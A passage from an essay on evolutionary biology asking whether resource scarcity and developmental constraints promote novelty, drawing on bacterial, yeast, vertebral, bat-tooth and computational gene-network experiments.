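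*Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* disputes how rare the innovation is. In its experiments, *E. coli* grown with citrate as the only carbon source produced several independent citrate users within 12 to 100 generations. The mutations were of the same kind, with extra copies of *citT* and a promoter from another gene. This makes it unlikely that the 15-year delay was due mainly to the rarity of the mutation. In Lenski's flasks, glucose was scarce enough to limit growth, but selection still mostly favored bacteria that used it better. Without glucose, selection favored bacteria that could use citrate.

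The new citrate users eliminated much of the diversity in the population, but one group that still depended on glucose survived alongside them. According to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, this group was better at using glucose. The citrate users later diversified.

### Yeast and scarce oxygen

A shortage of oxygen favoured a new kind of mat in bacteria but prevented the evolution of larger bodies in yeast. G. Ozan Bozdag and colleagues experimented with "snowflake" yeast, which lacks a gene that daughter cells need to separate from their mothers, so the cells stay attached in branching clusters. Large clusters sink faster than small ones, so the researchers selected for size in every population by letting a sample settle for four minutes each day and keeping only the yeast at the bottom of the tube.

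*Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* compared four groups of five yeast populations over 145 days, or about 800 generations. Average cluster size increased by 93 per cent in yeast that could not use oxygen, and by 97 per cent in yeast that depended on oxygen and had plenty of it, at 72 per cent of the present atmospheric level. In oxygen-dependent yeast at 24 per cent of the present level, it increased by only 8.9 per cent, which was not statistically significant. In the fourth group, which could use oxygen but could also ferment sugar without it, cluster size increased by 37 per cent at a similar oxygen level.

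Oxygen diffuses only a certain distance, θ, into a cluster before the outer cells use it up. In a cluster of radius r, the share of cells without oxygen is (1 − θ/r)³. If θ is 10 micrometres, that share is 12.5 per cent in a cluster with a radius of 20 micrometres and 42 per cent in one with a radius of 40. The researchers assume that respiration supports 6.8 times as much growth as fermentation. Doubling the radius from 20 to 40 micrometres then reduces the cells' average growth by 28 per cent, which can outweigh the benefit of sinking faster. Larger clusters have no such penalty if none of their cells use oxygen or if oxygen reaches all of them.

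To test this explanation, the team engineered large and small clusters that differed by two deleted genes and made them compete. The large clusters won when they did not use oxygen or had plenty of it, and lost at the intermediate oxygen level. This is strong evidence that the oxygen supply changed the direction of selection on size. It also makes the different foods or metabolisms in the original groups a less likely explanation for the result.

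In *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023) continued a similar experiment for 600 days, or about 3,000 generations, with 15 populations. All five populations that could not use oxygen evolved clusters visible to the naked eye. The clusters' average radius grew from 16 to 434 micrometres, about a 20,000-fold increase in volume, and the number of cells per cluster rose from around 100 to around 450,000. The ten populations that used oxygen, which was in short supply, stayed microscopic.

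The clusters became large through changes in their structure. At first, longer cells packed less tightly, which reduced the strain that breaks clusters apart. Later the branches became entangled, so a cluster could hold together even after some of the connections between cells had broken. By contrast, yeast cells that clump by sticking together can reach a visible size fairly easily, according to *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*. Changing structure was harder but led to more innovation in this case, though only in the lines where selection kept favoring larger size. The lines short of oxygen faced the same mechanical problem, and growing larger also put them at a disadvantage.

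### Release from competition

Many famous radiations began where competitors were few, which is odd if competition favours diversity. More than 500 species of cichlid fish evolved in Lake Victoria from a common ancestry in about 10,000 years, according to Stansfield and Parsons. They also discuss the Galápagos finches and the Caribbean anoles, lizards that repeatedly evolved six types in different microhabitats. The usual explanation is ecological release, in which a lineage enters a new environment, escapes its old competitors and spreads into unoccupied niches. Mass extinctions can create similar opportunities, as when mammals diversified after the dinosaurs died out.

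Experiments with *Pseudomonas* support the idea that empty niches matter. *Niche Occupation Limits Adaptive Radiation in Experimental Microcosms* (Brockhurst, Colegrave and colleagues, 2007) found that a diverse resident community limited radiation by occupying niches. *Co‐Existence Slows Diversification in Experimental Populations of E. coli and P. fluorescens* found that a second bacterial species slowed diversification. That paper also cites an experiment in which natural microbial communities had a similar effect, but another in which competition between closely related strains promoted diversification.

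These results fit together if we separate competition within a lineage from competition with species that already use the alternatives. In the two-food model with 500 units of each food, suppose that a rival species of 1,000 organisms already lives on food B. A mutant that switches to B gets 0.5 units, or 0.4 after the cost, while its relatives on food A get 0.5. The mutant does worse than its relatives, even though food A is just as scarce as before. Crowding in the old niche therefore favors switching when another niche is empty. A lineage that reaches an island may experience both conditions, because it escapes its competitors at first and then multiplies until its own members compete.

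Natural radiations are weaker evidence than the experiments because colonists also encounter different predators, climates and foods, and because lineages that reached an island without diversifying attract less attention. Release from competition also does not guarantee new forms. The ammonoid fossils described earlier show that survivors of mass extinctions can spread over much the same range of forms as their predecessors.

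### Pressure to change and the supply of mutations

Scarcity creates pressure to change by altering which variants have an advantage. It also usually reduces the population, so fewer new mutations arise in each generation.

Suppose a useful mutation occurs once in a billion births and gives its carrier an advantage of 2 per cent, so that about 4 per cent of these mutants avoid early extinction. In a population with 10 million births per generation, the mutation arises once in 100 generations and takes over about once in 2,500. If a food shortage reduces the population to a hundredth of that size, the average wait for a mutation that takes over increases to 250,000 generations. To compensate, the shortage would have to raise the mutation's advantage a hundredfold, to 200 per cent, which is impossible if the mutation can at most double its carrier's number of offspring.

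Chow and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the population at 3,000 whatever the supply. Their peak at intermediate supply therefore reflects pressure alone. In nature the peak could be at a higher supply, because a better-fed population also produces more mutants. When Rainey and Travisano repeated their experiment in unshaken flasks a hundredth as large, the pattern of diversification became much less predictable, which they attributed partly to the smaller number of mutants.

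Lenski's experiment, for a related reason, used a low concentration of glucose to prevent diversity. The scarce glucose kept the population small, and a small population produces less waste, so it was less likely that some of the bacteria would evolve to live on the waste of others.

Moderate scarcity helped when organisms could turn to another source that was available, worth using and not already taken. A shortage of oxygen favoured the wrinkly spreader because its cells could reach more oxygen at the surface by forming a mat. Oxygen shortage held back large yeast clusters because the cells inside had no other source, and a bigger cluster made their shortage worse. Extreme scarcity was less productive in Avida, where new functions no longer gave a net benefit. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* found that separate populations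 adapted to long starvation in very similar ways.

This supports the strong claim for some kinds of scarcity, at least if success is measured by the number of coexisting types, but it does not support a general rule that fewer resources are better. None of the four main experiments varied the pressure and the population size independently, so they do not show how severe a shortage can become before the loss of new mutations outweighs the advantage of being different.

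## How lineages get past a constraint

A shortage of food can favour new ways of living, but some constraints seem only to rule out useful forms. Nearly all mammals have seven neck vertebrae, so a giraffe's neck has seven very long bones and is much stiffer than a swan's, which has 22 to 25. Sauropod dinosaurs had up to 19, according to *Why sauropods had long necks; and why giraffes have short necks*. *Breaking constraint of mammalian axial formulae* reports that the number in mammals has rarely changed in over 200 million years.

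Neck vertebrae can still vary in shape even though their number is fixed. *Small‐ to medium‐sized mammals show greater morphological disparity in cervical than lumbar vertebrae* found more variety of shape in the neck than in the lower back, where the number of vertebrae does vary. The comparison can't show that fixing the number encouraged variety in shape, because necks and lower backs do different jobs.

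### Why the number rarely changes

In *Why do almost all mammals have seven cervical vertebrae?* (1999), the biologist Frietson Galis proposed that mutations often change the number of neck vertebrae but also cause cancers and other defects. The most common change is a cervical rib, a rib on the seventh vertebra, which normally has none. A vertebra with this rib has developed partly or wholly as a chest vertebra.

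In *Extreme selection in humans against homeotic transformations of cervical vertebrae*, Galis, Van Dooren and colleagues (2006) examined X-rays of 598 fetuses and infants that had died. They found cervical ribs in 54.8 per cent of those they could score, whereas the highest figure from any survey of adults was 1.1 per cent. To estimate a death rate, they assumed that 15 per cent of recognised pregnancies end in death before birth and that 1 per cent of babies die in their first year. For the share with cervical ribs, they used the least extreme percentages compatible with the data, which were 50.5 per cent for the dead and 2 per cent for adults.

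On those assumptions, 1,500 of every 10,000 fetuses die before birth, and about 758 of them have cervical ribs. Of the 85 babies who die in their first year, 43 have cervical ribs, as do 168 of the 8,415 who survive it. Of these 969 carriers, 78 per cent die before birth and 83 per cent die before their first birthday. About 9 per cent of those without cervical ribs die before their first birthday.

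A missing or reduced twelfth rib is a similar change lower in the spine. By the most pessimistic estimate, babies with this change are 73 per cent as likely as others to reach their first birthday, whereas for cervical ribs the figure is at most 19 per cent. Mammals also vary much more in the number of their chest vertebrae than neck vertebrae, with 9 chest vertebrae in one beaked whale and 23 in a sloth. The number has therefore evolved more where changing it does less harm, which is some of the best evidence for Galis's explanation.

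The rib itself probably kills very few of the carriers. Among the dead, cervical ribs were most common in those with several abnormalities, at least one of them major, such as a missing kidney. This is probably because the chemical signals that give vertebrae their identities also help control growth and keep the embryo's two sides symmetrical, so disturbing them affects much more than the neck. The boundary between chest and lower back forms later, when parts of the embryo develop more independently.

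The estimated death rate may still be too high. *The Epidemiological, Morphological, and Clinical Aspects of the Cervical Ribs in Humans* cites a Finnish survey in which 37.7 per cent of 199 electively aborted fetuses had cervical ribs. If only 15 per cent of fetuses die, deaths alone can't reduce that figure to the 1 or 2 per cent found in adults. Either the sample was unusual or many of these ribs disappear. Galis and colleagues found no decline with age, but they could check this only among fetuses and infants that had died. If healthy fetuses lose the ribs more often than sick ones do, comparing the dead with adults exaggerates the harm. The link with other abnormalities does not depend on that comparison.

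### What differs in sloths and manatees

Manatees and two-toed sloths usually have six neck vertebrae, and three-toed sloths have eight or nine. Varela-Lasheras, Bakker and colleagues (2011), in *Breaking evolutionary and pleiotropic constraints in mammals*, compared their skeletons with those of related mammals. The sloths and manatees had many defects, including fused vertebrae, lopsided ribs and breastbones that had not hardened properly. Anteaters, armadillos, dugongs and hyraxes with seven neck vertebrae had no conspicuous defects. Unexpectedly, six of the 11 dugongs had six neck vertebrae. All six had skeletal abnormalities, as did the one anteater and two hyraxes with an unusual number of neck vertebrae.

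Sloths and manatees therefore seem to have changed their number of neck vertebrae without avoiding the side effects. Varela-Lasheras and colleagues suggest that the side effects harm these animals less because they move little and have very slow metabolisms. A slow metabolism should cause less DNA damage and so fewer cancers. A misplaced rib can press on the nerves and blood vessels of the arm, but in humans this is worst in athletes, so it may do little harm to an animal as inactive as a sloth.

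This hypothesis is about survival, but the evidence for it comes mostly from skeletons. Some of the classification is debatable, since the researchers counted fused neck vertebrae as a defect in sloths but as a probable adaptation to digging in armadillos. A high frequency of cervical ribs also may not mean that a constraint had relaxed. *Extraordinary incidence of cervical ribs indicates vulnerable condition in Late Pleistocene mammoths* interprets it as a sign that the population was vulnerable.

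Buchholtz and Stepien deny that sloths changed the number of neck vertebrae. They argue that the first seven vertebrae are still neck vertebrae, and that the tissue that helps form the ribs near the breastbone shifted instead. Varela-Lasheras and colleagues reply that this can't explain the shapes of the bones. In most of their three-toed sloths, the eighth vertebra had no ribs and looked like a neck vertebra in every respect. In *Homeotic transformations reflect departure from the mammalian ‘rule of seven’ cervical vertebrae* (2018), Böhmer, Amson and colleagues also attribute the sloths' necks to a change in the identity of the vertebrae.

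Dogs are a simpler example of relaxed selection. Extra toes, which selection normally removes, are common in many breeds, and some breed standards require them. Human care lets dogs with congenital abnormalities survive and breed.

### Novelty as the breakdown of a constraint

Some biologists define novelty partly by the loss of a constraint. In *The Generation of Variation and the Developmental Basis for Evolutionary Novelty*, Hallgrímsson, Jamniczky and colleagues (2012) call a trait novel if two things happened as it evolved. The lineage moved from one adaptive peak to another, where a peak is a form that does better than similar forms. An ancestral developmental constraint also broke down, so that development produced variation in a direction where there had been little or none.

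Selection moves a population toward higher fitness, so it cannot take one across a valley of lower fitness to another peak. But the peaks move when the demands on a trait change. Fins evolved into limbs when pushing against the ground came to matter more than moving through water. Limbs correspond to the fins of ancestral fish, so they don't meet Müller and Wagner's 1991 definition of a novelty, but they do meet this one.

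The necks of sloths probably do not qualify. Altered necks arise in other mammals too, but selection removes most of them, so the constraint is selective. Hallgrímsson and colleagues exclude selective constraints, even when selection acts on early embryos. In *Evolutionary Novelties*, Galis and Metz (2007) instead consider selection against the side effects of mutations the main obstacle to new body plans, because the mutations themselves are common. They expect new forms to last when that selection relaxes, for example after a mass extinction.

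If a trait counts as novel only when a constraint has broken down, then constraint is an obstacle to novelty by definition, just as Gould's broad definition made positive constraint nearly true by definition. This leaves open how much a constraint hindered a lineage and how much of it had to break down. Hallgrímsson and colleagues suggest that traits may become linked again in new ways after a breakdown, so a novel form can have constraints of its own.

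They also propose a test. A constraint has broken down if selection can produce a change in a descendant but not in a group that resembles the ancestor. The butterfly eyespots described earlier nearly meet this test, since breeders could not separate the colours in *Bicyclus*, but the colours diverged in wild *Heteropsis*.

### Gene duplication

A gene with an essential function can hardly change, because most mutations that might give it a new function damage the old one. Sometimes a copying error leaves the genome with two copies of the gene. One copy can then keep the old function, leaving the other free to change.

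Galis and Metz give the example of opsins, the proteins in the light-sensitive pigments of the eye. Several times in vertebrate evolution, an opsin gene duplicated and the copies came to encode different pigments. In Lenski's bacteria, the duplication that let them use citrate likewise left the original transporter gene regulated as before.

Peterson and Müller describe loss as the most likely fate of a spare gene copy, though some copies gain a new function and in other cases the two copies divide the old gene's functions between them. If mutations disable a spare copy once in a million generations on average and give it a useful new function once in 100 million, only about one copy in a hundred will gain the new function before being disabled. A second copy can also cause immediate harm by making too much of a protein. Galis and Metz mention *Sox3*, a human gene whose duplication probably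 disturbs the development of the pituitary gland.

Development can also copy whole body parts. A single growth signal in the flank of a chick embryo is enough to start an extra limb. Such parts are complete when they first appear, but they rarely persist because they nearly always have harmful side effects. A duplicated gene is less disruptive, but Peterson and Müller caution that keeping two diverging copies does not necessarily make an abrupt change in form more likely.

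### Parts that stop varying together

Lineages can also get past a constraint by separating parts that used to change together. The usual example is the cichlids' two sets of jaws. In the standard explanation, the throat jaws took over crushing and grinding food, which left the mouth jaws free to specialise in catching it. But this division of labour does not show that the two sets vary independently. If the same genes affect both, selection on one will still change the other.

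Researchers have measured this kind of separation in primate limbs. Front and hind limbs develop in much the same way, so a mutation that lengthens one tends to lengthen the other. Hallgrímsson and colleagues report that the corresponding bones of the two limbs vary together less in apes and humans than in Old World monkeys. Apes and humans also use their limbs in very different ways. Gibbons swing from branches, chimpanzees and gorillas walk on their knuckles, and humans walk upright.

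Weakening the link between two traits can let them evolve in opposite directions much faster. In the earlier example, front and hind legs each had a variance of 1 and their covariance was 0.8, so selection for longer front legs and shorter hind legs changed each by only 0.2 per generation. If the covariance falls to 0.3, each changes by 0.7, three and a half times as much. But when selection favors lengthening both, the weaker link slows the response from 1.8 to 1.3 per generation.

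It's less clear what happened first. Hallgrímsson and colleagues think the link weakened early in ape evolution, perhaps because selection already favoured different front and hind limbs, and that this made further divergence easier. On that account, the weaker link was partly a result of the divergence and partly a cause. The evidence also comes from living species in essentially one group, so it can't show how far the limbs would have diverged if the link hadn't weakened.

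### Plastic responses

Plasticity is the capacity of one genotype to develop differently in different environments. Mutation creates a variant in one individual at a time, but a change in the environment can alter a whole population in one generation. The new environment may also reveal cryptic variation, genetic differences that had no visible effect before. Selection can then act on forms that were previously absent or hidden.

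Flatfish such as plaice probably show how a lineage can get past a constraint. Their ancestors were symmetrical, but adult flatfish have both eyes on one side of the head. In most symmetrical animals, parents do not pass on which side is slightly larger, so selection for a larger left or right side has no effect. In some species, however, one side always differs from the other, and chance or the environment determines which. The biologist A. Richard Palmer argues that this kind of asymmetry often evolves first, and that genes come to fix the direction later. Biologists call such a change, from an environmental cause to a genetic one, genetic assimilation.

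According to Hallgrímsson and colleagues, flatfish meet both parts of their definition because a heritable asymmetry evolved along with a move from open water to life on the bottom. However, this history is inferred from patterns across species, and nobody observed the direction of the asymmetry becoming heritable.

Uller, Milocco and colleagues (2024) argue in *Twenty years on from Developmental Plasticity and Evolution* that biologists have concentrated too much on cryptic variation. They think it matters more where the environment moves the population relative to the adaptive peaks. Suppose a trait has peaks at 0 and 10, with the lowest point between them at 4, and a population ranges from 1 to 3. If warmer water only exposes hidden differences and widens the range to 0.5 to 3.5, selection still pushes the whole population toward 0. If it raises every animal's trait value by 4, the range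 becomes 5 to 7 and selection pushes toward 10, even with no more heritable variation than before.

The same shift could as easily carry a population away from a better form. A plastic response depends on how development works, and Uller and colleagues accept that some forms will not develop in any environment. The population also needs some heritable variation to climb the new peak, and without genetic change it may lose the new form when the water cools.

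### Bat teeth

The more than 200 species of noctilionoid bats together eat almost everything mammals eat, including fruit, nectar, insects, fish and blood. Their teeth vary greatly in size and number. *Breaking free*, an account by the researchers who studied them, says this diversity evolved in "only 30-ish million years", although their paper dates the group itself to 45 million years ago.

In *Bat teeth illuminate the diversification of mammalian tooth classes*, Sadier, Anthwal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the inhibitory cascade, the rule that predicts the relative sizes of mouse molars, also applies to these bats. The molars of 63.7 per cent of species fell within the range the rule allows, but the premolars, the teeth between the canines and the molars, did so in only 8 per cent. This difference suggests that a single cascade does not control both kinds of tooth.

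Scans of embryos from eight species suggested why. Premolars and molars start from two separate buds at the same stage, with new premolars appearing toward the front of the jaw and new molars toward the back. As jaws get shorter, the premolar row loses its middle tooth, while the molar row loses its last.

Jaw growth seems to modify both cascades. New teeth can form only at a certain distance from existing ones, so a fast-growing jaw makes room for them sooner. In long-jawed nectar-feeding bats, growth in the premolar region peaked at three times the rate seen in bats with intermediate jaws, and two premolars appeared almost together. Short-jawed fruit eaters had no such peak. A Turing-type model with growth at the tips of the rows reproduced the order of teeth in two of the four main jaw types. The model matched the size differences in a short-jawed species only after the researchers added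 another chemical gradient, which they assumed.

The evidence that growth is the cause is only suggestive, because the researchers compared species and did not change how fast any jaw grew. The adult premolars are also an imperfect test of the cascade, because two of them replace milk teeth, and the cascade would directly affect only the milk teeth.

It is also doubtful that the bats escaped a rule that governed both kinds of tooth in their ancestors. Sadier and colleagues note that lower premolars and molars also tend to develop in opposite directions in ferrets, shrews and opossums, so the two rows may have been independent long before these bats diversified. That independence could have helped the bats, but it can't explain why their teeth became so much more varied than those of other mammals. The changes in jaw growth are a more likely explanation. They altered the results of a spacing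 mechanism that the bats kept. This fits the description in *Breaking free* of diversity arising "both thanks to and against developmental constraints".

### Whether escape refutes the strong claim

The best argument that loosening a constraint promotes novelty is that novelty has repeatedly appeared where a constraint was weaker. Apes evolved new ways of moving after their arms and legs became freer to evolve separately, while most monkeys still walk on four legs. The colours of butterfly eyespots diverged only where the wing no longer responded to the signal in just one way. Birds, which have no fixed number of neck vertebrae, evolved long, flexible necks that no mammal has. In all these cases novelty came with weaker constraint, contrary to the strong claim that constraints promote it.

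A defender of the strong claim can reply that the constraint had been useful earlier. Hallgrímsson and colleagues trace the similarity of the two pairs of limbs to an ancient duplication, in which the second pair reused the developmental pattern of the first. The shared pattern that later kept ape limbs from diverging had first supplied a complete second pair. Loosening the link was useful partly because most of the pattern stayed in place. Gene duplication also works only if one copy keeps doing the old job. Sloths' necks seem to have changed mainly because selection stopped removing the side effects. Sloths have fused vertebrae and poorly formed breastbones, and it isn't clear from their skeletons what they gained in return.

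I would not need to be right about apes for the general claim to fail: the neck is enough.

Their fixed number of neck vertebrae has kept mammals from evolving a kind of neck that birds have, with no demonstrated benefit, so the strong claim cannot hold for constraints in general. It can still hold in a narrower form, in which some constraints help establish a useful system but later limit it unless they loosen.

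These cases do not prove the narrower version. Proving it would require comparing them with lineages that never had the constraint, but no four-limbed animal evolved its hind limbs from a separate pattern. The cases are also a biased sample, because biologists can study the lineages that escaped a constraint but not the forms that an unbroken constraint prevented.

It is also hard to predict which constraints will loosen. The sea urchin network described earlier stayed much the same for tens of millions of years and then changed extensively in one lineage. The number of neck vertebrae in mammals has had far longer to change, but only sloths and manatees have clearly departed from seven.

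## Computer experiments that vary the constraint

A programmer can evolve two simulated populations that differ in a single limit, repeat the run fifty times, and then give both populations the same new problem. No one can rerun the history of mammals this way with a freely varying number of neck vertebrae. The Avida experiments varied the food supply, and other simulations have varied the penalty for regulatory links, the way environments change, and the rule for admitting new ideas. These experiments come closer than the fossil record to testing the strong claim, but the systems are very simple, and in most of them the programmer decided beforehand which forms would count as useful.

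### A gene network that stores past forms

Watson, Wagner and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"*, studied how selection alters the correlations that development imposes on traits, and so alters the variation that later selection can use. Their model organism has N traits, each of which can be positive or negative. Its genotype has two parts. G is a list of starting values, one for each trait. B is a table of regulatory links, in which b_ij is the effect of trait j on trait i. Development begins with P(0) = G and repeats the rule

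P(t + 1) = P(t) + τ₁σ(BP(t)) − τ₂P(t).

BP(t) adds up the influences on each trait, and σ (the hyperbolic tangent) squeezes each total into the range from −1 to 1. The constant τ₁ sets how strongly the links act, and τ₂ sets how quickly a trait decays toward zero if nothing sustains it.

For example, suppose two traits activate each other with a strength of 1, τ₁ is 1 and τ₂ is 0.2. If the traits start at 0.5 and −0.1, the first step takes them to about 0.30 and 0.38. Activation from the first trait has made the second positive, and both then climb toward 5, where activation and decay balance.

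Fitness depends on how well the adult matches a target S, a pattern of pluses and minuses that represents the current environment and changes from time to time. A mutant replaces the existing genotype if it is fitter. Mutations change the links much more slowly than the starting values.

Selection changes the links much as a learning rule would. Raising b_ij by a small amount ε adds εP_j to the total influence on trait i. This improves fitness if εP_j has the same sign as S_i, the value the environment favours for that trait. Once the organism is fairly well adapted, P_j has the same sign as S_j. Selection therefore makes the link more positive if the environment favours the same sign for both traits, and more negative if it favours opposite signs. Over many environments, b_ij comes to reflect how often the same sign was favoured for both traits. Neuroscientists know this as Hebb's rule,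 often summarised as "neurons that fire together wire together".

The process needs no foresight, because a link spreads by improving the body in the present environment and affects later variation only as a side effect. *Evolutionary Connectionism* credits the biologist Rupert Riedl with an early version of this idea, that developmental constraints evolve to mimic the constraints the environment imposes.

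*Reimplementation of "The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and Developmental Memory"* independently repeated two of the experiments, closely matched the original results, and then tested how much such a network can store. The target changed every 2,000 generations. After evolution, the program gave the network random starting values and counted how often the network developed one of the old targets, or one with every sign reversed. With 16 traits, this happened 96 per cent of the time when there were three targets but only 2 per cent when there were four. These figures are averages of only three runs, and the result also depended on which targets the program used. In a larger version, whose targets were portraits of Charles Darwin and Donald Hebb, moving one portrait sideways by two pixels made recall much worse.

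*Pheidole* ants may be a natural example. Stansfield and Parsons describe several species in which researchers can induce a "supersoldier" caste in the laboratory, although these lineages had apparently not used this developmental programme for 45 to 60 million years. The caste looks like a stored form, but the genes may also have lasted because they have other functions in the ant. *Evolution by natural induction* (2025) raises the possibility that networks whose connections give way slightly under stress could store patterns in a similar way without natural selection. If living networks do this, a match between an organism's developmental bias and its past environments would not by itself show that selection produced the bias.

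### Producing forms that selection never favoured

In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) tested whether the same kind of network could go beyond reproducing old forms and produce useful ones that it had never been selected for.

Their organisms are schematic insects with four parts, such as antennae and front wings. Four traits describe each part, so there are 16 traits and 65,536 possible patterns. Each part has 16 possible states, but only two are useful, for example complete front wings or no front wings. That leaves 16 useful insects, or eight if each one and its mirror image count as the same. The researchers selected for three of the eight in turn, froze the links, gave the network 5,000 random sets of starting values and recorded what developed.

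How often the target switched strongly affected which insects the network produced. When the target switched every two generations, the network produced one compromise insect that matched none of the three targets. When it switched every four million generations, the network produced only the first target. At 40,000 generations, the network produced all three, along with three of the other useful insects, though not often. No switching rate produced all eight.

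Kouvaris and colleagues attribute this to over-fitting, a familiar problem in machine learning in which a model learns the accidents of its examples along with the general pattern. If front wings happened to occur with a tail in two of the three past environments, the network would build in a link between them, even though future insects may need one without the other. Programmers reduce over-fitting by adding noise to the examples or by penalising complicated models. The researchers did the equivalent in evolution. They either added random noise to the targets or charged a cost for regulatory links, so that fitness became

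f = b − λc,

where b is the match with the target, c is the cost of the links and λ is the weight given to that cost. One version of c was the average squared strength of the links, which favours weak links. The other was the average absolute strength, which favours having few links. The control had the same network, the same three targets and a moderate switching rate, but no noise and no cost.

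Noise and the penalty on strong links helped a little. Insects outside the original three appeared more often than in the control, but one of the eight was still missing. Noise postponed over-fitting but did not prevent it. With the penalty that favoured few links, the network produced all eight insects.

A simplified calculation shows why the two costs differ. Suppose that each environment adds 1 to the link between two traits if it favours the same sign for both, and subtracts 1 if it favours opposite signs. After three environments, two traits that belong to the same front wing and always go together have a link of 3. Two traits from different parts that agreed twice and disagreed once have a link of 1. A cost on squared strength shrinks every link in proportion, so if it halves them they become 1.5 and 0.5, and the accidental link survives. A cost on absolute strength takes the same amount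 from each. If that amount is 1.5, the links become 1.5 and 0, and the parts can vary separately. (If two parts had agreed in all three environments, neither cost could have shown that they were independent.)

This experiment provides the controlled comparison that biology could not. Among otherwise similar networks with the same history, those with an additional limit produced more useful novelty and kept more variety. Kouvaris and colleagues measured the range of forms in bits, where each bit doubles the number of equally common forms. The untrained network had 16 bits, the one with few links had four, and the others had fewer than four. The limit prevented selection from narrowing development as far as it otherwise would have.

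The limit also had to be about the right strength. The best results came with λ at values such as 0.22, but at 0.4 the penalty outweighed the benefit of any links and the network learned nothing. Every "new" insect combined parts that selection had already favoured. The experiment used environments designed to reward such combinations and did not require any new kind of part.

Draghi and Whitlock (2012) got a less encouraging result from another developmental-network model. Populations that had evolved plastic responses to a changing environment had more heritable variation than populations that had evolved in a constant one. When two traits had needed to change together, mutations tended to change them together. Yet these populations did not respond much faster to selection. The correlations between traits also changed quickly, so a useful bias might not last long enough to matter.

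### Goals that change in a regular way

Changing environments can have a similar effect without any cost on links. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, evolved logic circuits, which turn four true-or-false inputs into one true-or-false output. One goal was

(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z),

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. In the control this goal stayed fixed for the whole run. In the other treatment it changed every 20 generations, and each new goal replaced one of the parts, for example by turning an XOR into an EQ, which is true if its inputs are the same. The researchers also evolved RNA molecules toward shapes that shared the same loops.

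Populations with changing goals came to adapt to each familiar goal quickly, often in one generation and with one or two mutations. Control populations, which had evolved under a fixed goal, took about a dozen times as many generations. In the circuits, a mutation in one part also disturbed the other parts less. The populations with changing goals had less genetic variation than the controls, so greater variation does not explain their faster adaptation.

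Parter and colleagues then made the two groups compete on goals that neither had encountered. When the goal combined familiar parts in a new way, descendants of the changing-goal group took over in about 75 per cent of the circuit runs and 68 per cent of the RNA runs. When one part of the goal was new, they won about 70 per cent of the circuit runs but had no significant advantage in the RNA runs. When the goal was a random function with no such parts, the two groups were equally likely to win.

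As the last result shows, a learned bias helps in experiments of this kind only when new environments share structure with the old ones, as in the earlier calculation with two traits. Here the programmers decided how often the environments would share structure. Changing the goals was not enough by itself. When Parter and colleagues switched between unrelated random goals, the populations typically found no design that could adapt quickly to both.

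The fast-adapting circuits usually had more gates than the best possible circuit for a single goal. When the researchers fixed the goal and penalised extra gates even slightly, the circuits lost much of their capacity for useful variation within a few tens of generations.

### A cost on connections

A pressure toward economy destroyed the circuits' ability to adapt, but Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) found in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* that a different pressure toward economy could create that ability.

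They evolved small networks that read an eight-pixel "retina" and reported whether a particular kind of pattern appeared on both its left and right halves. The control selected only for correct answers. The other treatment also selected for a low total connection cost, based on the squared length of the connections. The cost pressure was deliberately weak, affecting selection only a quarter of the time. Each treatment had 50 runs of 25,000 generations, and the task never changed.

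The researchers measured modularity with Q, which compares the number of connections inside groups of nodes with the number expected by chance. A network split into two equal halves with no connections between them would have a Q of 0.5. The median Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs belonged to separate modules in 56 per cent of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it.

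The networks with the extra limit also did better at the task. Their median network answered every pattern correctly, while the median control answered 98 per cent correctly. The researchers then took perfect networks from both treatments and changed the question from whether *both* halves contained a pattern to whether *either* did. Networks with the limit needed a median of 3 generations to adapt, and the controls needed 65. When the question changed from *either* to *both*, the medians were 12 and 222.5 generations.

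Clune and colleagues found that the result did not come merely from having a second objective. It held when they penalized the number of connections instead of their length. It also held when they scrambled the positions of the inputs, so the benefit did not depend on the left and right pixels being far apart.

Their map of possible networks suggests how the cost worked. Perfect networks existed at almost every combination of cost and modularity, so selection for correct answers alone did not favor modular ones. Below a certain cost, though, the lower-cost perfect networks were more modular. The cost pushed populations away from the high-cost, less modular designs where many of the controls remained. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) reports a similar comparison in which the cost also led to modules made of smaller modules. Without the cost, such hierarchies did not evolve even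 when the task had a hierarchical structure.

The penalties had opposite effects because they favoured different designs. In the retina task, modular networks incurred the smallest connection penalties, and they are easy to rearrange. In the circuits, modular designs tended to use more gates than necessary, so a penalty on gates selected against them. Calling both penalties "parsimony" would hide this difference. Anyone who wants a limit to promote novelty has to know which designs it favours.

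The retina experiment had a proper control and a large effect, so it is strong evidence that a limit can help, but it is weaker evidence about living things. Both questions used the same two subproblems, so the experiment did not test adaptation to an unrelated task. Selection does seem to favor shorter connections in brains and blood vessels, but Clune and colleagues say that the drawbacks of connections in gene networks need more study.

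### Direct and developmental encodings

Engineers who evolve robots on a computer face a similar choice about how a genome specifies a machine. A direct encoding gives every feature its own number, while a developmental encoding gives the genome growth rules that can use the same instruction in several places.

Suppose a robot has four legs with three joints each, and each joint has ten possible settings. A direct encoding needs 12 numbers and allows 10¹² combinations. A simple developmental encoding specifies one leg and repeats it, so it needs three numbers and allows 1,000 combinations. If the best gait uses all four legs alike, the developmental encoding can produce it from a search space a billion times smaller. If one motor is weak and its leg needs a different setting, this encoding cannot produce the best gait, but the direct encoding still can. A more flexible developmental encoding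 could add a rule for the exceptional leg, but this would enlarge the search space.

The same failure occurred in an actual experiment with the schematic insects. To measure the speed of adaptation, Kouvaris and colleagues kept the evolved links fixed and let only the starting values change, for up to 2,500 generations. Networks that had evolved with noise or either kind of cost adapted faster on average than the control. But the control, the noisy treatment and the treatment with weak links all failed to reach one of the eight targets, because no set of starting values could produce it. Selection could have reached that target one trait at a time if each trait had been set directly by its own gene, although the developmental networks were faster at reaching most of the others.

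### An artificial world without a fitness function

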